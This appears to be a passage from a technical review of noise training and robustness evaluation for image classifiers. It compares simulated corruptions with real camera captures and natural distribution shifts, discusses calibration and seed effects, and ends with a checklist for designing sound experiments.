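For the supplement to *Learning from Noise*, the researchers tested the networks with noise recorded from a real event camera, which they pointed at a motionless scene under constant light so that everything it reported was noise. Random-rate training again gave the best and most stable accuracy for three of the four types of network. The fourth, a graph network, did better with fixed-rate training when the recorded noise was close to that rate. The benefit of simulated training noise thus mostly carried over to a real sensor, but the recorded noise came from only one still scene.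 In normal use, the noise changes with the brightness of the scene and the temperature of the sensor.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different camera settings. A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original files correctly. On the test photographs, it averaged 50.2% over 27 manual settings and 32.2% with the camera's automatic exposure. With the best manual settings, it reached 80.1%.

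Noise causes only part of these losses. The photo collection, ImageNet-ES, tests the whole process of taking a picture. The recorded signal is about 160,000 times as strong at the brightest manual setting as at the darkest, so some of the photographs are almost entirely black or white.

Baek and colleagues also used it to compare simulated and real training data. They trained a ResNet-50 further on a small set of photographs, with or without strong digital distortions and real camera captures:

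| Added to the training images | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital distortions | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digital distortions raised accuracy by 6.4 points on simulated corruptions but not on real photographs, while training on camera captures had nearly the opposite effect. A developer who looked only at the ImageNet-C scores would have chosen the wrong training data for this camera. But the extra training used only about 1,000 different pictures. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 whose main training included similar distortions scored 61.4% on the manual settings, 11.2 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. It was also trained on a larger image collection, so it is unclear how much the distortions contributed.

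A screen emits light, while most objects reflect it, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) also notes. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting arrangements. With automatic exposure, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 17.6% for a ResNet-50 and from 94.7% to 62.8% for the largest DINOv2 model. A somewhat smaller DINOv2 model lost only about 11 points on ImageNet-C.

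Some repairs also worked less well with a real camera. Recomputing the normalization statistics, which had helped on ImageNet-C, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to 34.2%, but raised it on the printed pictures from 13.1% to 20.0%.

### Do simulated corruptions predict natural shifts?

Deployment can also bring new places, viewpoints and kinds of object, which added noise does not imitate. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether networks that resist simulated corruptions also cope with these natural shifts in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a new test set collected the same way as the original.

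More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so the researchers subtracted this effect. From ordinary models, they estimated the accuracy β(x) to expect on the new test set from a model that scores x on the old one. A model's effective robustness is then

$$\rho = A_\text{new} - \beta(A_\text{old})$$

If ordinary models that score 76% on the old set score 64% on the new one, a model that scores 76% on the old set and 67% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

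Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped on new test sets, but it didn't always help, and the gains were small. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while an ordinary model of equal accuracy would have lost 8.6.

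The ImageNetV2 results are good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general reliability. They are weaker evidence about noisy sensors, because ImageNetV2's pictures are no noisier than ImageNet's.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, placing two in the same group if training on them had similar effects on robustness. Robustness on test sets with three corruptions from every group had an average correlation of 0.75 with robustness to five natural shifts, compared with 0.65 for ImageNet-C and 0.70 for a related benchmark.

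Balancing the corruptions helped a little, but it can't explain most of the difference from the correlation of 0.24, because both older benchmarks reached correlations of about 0.86 or higher on ImageNetV2 in this study. The difference more likely comes from how robustness was measured. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate networks on both kinds of test, whereas Taori and colleagues had removed this effect. The plain drop may be enough for choosing between finished models, since higher general accuracy is useful wherever it comes from, but the corrected measure is needed to tell whether noise training prepares a network for natural shifts.

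More recent work compares simulated corruptions with their real counterparts. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All had trained on one set of street photographs. The researchers compared their scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow:

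| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real conditions it represents. The researchers regard the high average correlation as support for simulated tests. It supports using them to rank models, but two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if real fog reduces accuracy twice as much as simulated fog. Higher accuracy in good weather also probably raises both scores, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

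Testing a network in simulated conditions doesn't establish how reliable it will be in use, even when the simulation looks realistic. To test crowd-counting networks, *CrowdCC* (2026) adjusted simulated rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range of real weather photographs. The researchers caution that this match doesn't show whether the models would rank the same way in real weather.

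Accuracy on single images can also fail to show how errors build up in a system that uses its earlier estimates to make later ones. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) examines software that maps its surroundings from a moving camera, where one bad match between images can distort the rest of the map. It therefore compares how often each method fails, and how the methods rank, under simulated and real corruptions.

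### Confident errors and uneven losses

Classifiers usually give each answer a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Accuracy doesn't measure how reliable these estimates are. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The two-feature example shows how noise can ruin calibration. The confidence there is $1/(1+e^{-2|S|})$, where S is the score from the weights given earlier. With added noise of standard deviation 1, the averages are:

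| Cell | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A(clean, clean) | about 100% | about 100% |
| A(clean, noisy) | 69.7% | 99.5% |
| A(noisy, noisy) | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| A(noisy, clean) | 93.2% | about 79% |

On noisy inputs, the clean-trained rule gives about 97% of its answers with more than 99% confidence, and about 30% of those answers are wrong. A hospital that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would miss nearly all the errors. The noise-trained rule is perfectly calibrated on noisy inputs. After a sensor upgrade, however, its confidence would be too low, and the hospital would send the doctor many cases that the rule had classified correctly.

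Confidence can still help rank images even if it is too high overall. In the experiment with printed pictures, Baek and colleagues photographed each picture with 27 camera settings and kept the shot for which the network's confidence was highest. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% to 43.3%, although always choosing the best of the 27 shots would have given 63.1%. The researchers warn that the method can fail with overconfident networks.

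Software meant to flag unfamiliar inputs may miss bad photographs. In the tests on ImageNet-ES, one recent detector accepted many photographs as familiar at camera settings where the classifier's accuracy was close to zero. Older methods based on the classifier's confidence did better, although the newer detector was better at recognising new kinds of object, which it was designed to do.

An average can also hide a complete failure on some classes. If ten classes are equally common, a network that is always right on nine of them and always wrong on the tenth scores 90%. *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different score. Its networks mark the defective pixels in an image, and the Dice score measures how well the marked area matches the true one:

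$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels marked} + \text{pixels truly defective}}$$

At moderate noise, with a variance of 0.0001, some clean-trained networks had Dice scores of about 0.05, while noise-trained ones scored about 0.85. Under the strongest noise, clean-trained networks often marked almost the whole image as defective. If 10% of the pixels are defective, marking every pixel as defective gives a Dice score of 2 × 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.18. The score can therefore rise as the noise gets worse, even though the result is useless.

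### Equal on clean data, different under noise

Two classifiers can be almost equally accurate on clean data but differ much more on noisy data. In the two-feature example, the clean-trained rule has weights of 50 and 1. A rule with weights of 5 and 1 is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs. It would make only about one more error than the clean-trained rule on 1,000 clean examples, a difference that would be hard to detect with a clean test set of ordinary size. On noisy inputs, it is right 74.9% of the time, 5.2 points higher than the clean-trained rule.

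Hammad and El-Sankary (2019), in *Practical Considerations for Accuracy Evaluation in Sensor-Based Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, found that noise changed the relative accuracy of several kinds of classifier. They trained the classifiers to recognise 19 activities, such as rowing and climbing stairs, from 45 motion-sensor readings. The accuracy of a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, differed by 0.3 points on the original data. With Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the neural network was 4.36 points ahead. At 25 decibels, a simpler method that had been less accurate than the random forest overtook it.

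Two copies of one network can react differently to noise even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When a network trains on clean handwritten digits, for example, the weights on the always-black corner pixels stay at their random starting values. Two copies could therefore give identical answers on every clean digit but react differently when a noisy sensor makes the corners flicker.

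A researcher who trains one network per condition can mistake a lucky random seed for an effect of training noise. Repeating the test with new noise doesn't help, because it tests the same network. Training ten or more networks per setting, as Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

### How the details of adding noise change the result

Two researchers can both report "Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2" and give their networks quite different inputs if one adds the noise before resizing the images and the other adds it afterwards. Suppose the software halves each image's width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels. If the noise is independent across pixels, averaging halves the noise's σ, so the first researcher's network receives noise with a σ of 0.1 while the second's receives the full 0.2.

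*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) finds that smaller input images and wider filters in the first layer weaken noise before it reaches the later layers. If two networks use different input sizes, a difference in their accuracy on noisy images may therefore come more from the resizing than from what they learned.

Clipping, which forces every value back into the range from 0 to 1, also changes the noise. For a black pixel, noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.2 would make half of the noisy values negative. Clipping turns these into 0, which raises the pixel's average brightness to 0.08 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.12. Clipping therefore brightens dark areas and weakens the noise there, but it hardly affects mid-grey areas. If the training code clips and the test code doesn't, the noise differs even when σ is the same.

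Researchers also have to decide whether to add new noise on every pass through the training data. With 20 passes, new noise gives the network 20 noisy versions of each picture, and averaging over them would reduce the random part by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. But a factory that has only old recordings from a noisy sensor has one noisy version of each reading, so an experiment that adds new noise on every pass may overestimate the A(noisy, noisy) that the factory can reach.

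In the event-camera study, Kowalczyk and colleagues found that training at a single noise rate mainly helped near that rate. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, one type of network averaged 39.0% accuracy over all noise levels after training at a fixed rate and 45.6% after training at random rates.

### Why simulated tests are still worth running

Developers can test a network with simulated noise without collecting new photographs or labels. *AgroVisNet* applied five corruptions, each at five strengths, to existing plant photographs. The network's near-perfect accuracy on clean photographs did not reveal its sensitivity to brightness. The mildest increase in brightness lowered accuracy to 90.2%, and the strongest reduction lowered it to 23.2%. A developer who learns this before deployment can add brighter and darker photographs to the training data or control the exposure.

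Simulation also lets experimenters separate causes of error that occur together in real use. A photograph taken at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once, so an error on it doesn't show which fault to repair. Experimenters can find out by adding one fault at a time. They also know the correct label for every corrupted image and can repeat the test exactly after changing the network.

Failing a test with simulated noise is more informative than passing it. If mild, realistic noise causes many errors, the network depends on details that a sensor can easily disturb. Passing rules out only that weakness. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) accepts simulated benchmarks as effective stress tests, but adds that degradation of the same nominal strength can affect models differently. Taori and colleagues reported the strongest evidence against corruption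 scores as a general measure, but did not want researchers to abandon them.

### What a sound experiment would include

Suppose a company wants to know how a network will perform on a sensor that may be noisier or cleaner than the one behind its training data. A good experiment would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Measure the real noise first, including how it depends on brightness and how it varies between neighbouring pixels. Textured scenes are better for this than a plain board, because the camera may smooth plain areas.
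2. Choose several noise levels, from none to somewhat above the worst the company expects. Train at every level and test every network at every level, which fills all four cells and shows where accuracy starts to fall steeply.
3. Train at least five networks per condition with different seeds, and also train some on a mixture of levels. Record the order of resizing, noise and clipping, and whether the noise changes on each pass.
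4. Test on a type of noise that was absent from training. For a model trained on web images, standard noise and blur may not qualify, since Li and colleagues found that such collections already contain them.
5. Collect labelled data from the real devices, if possible by recording the same objects with the old and new sensors. Keep these data out of training and use them to check whether the simulation predicted both the ranking of the networks and the size of their losses.
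6. Report accuracy for each class, the worst condition as well as the average, and how often highly confident answers are wrong. For systems with several sensors, add the tests that Hammad and El-Sankary ran for lower measurement precision and for the failure of individual sensors.
7. Give a range for every result that reflects the choice of test items, the seeds and the noise draws. If noise changes whether the network is right on about 10% of the items, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 1 point with 1,000 items and half a point with 4,000. Rare failures need more data, since even 3,000 tests without an error can only rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 0.1%.
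8. If someone could gain by fooling the system, run a separate test with attacks adapted to its defences. No result from the other steps can replace this one, because a network can do well under random noise and still fail under attack.
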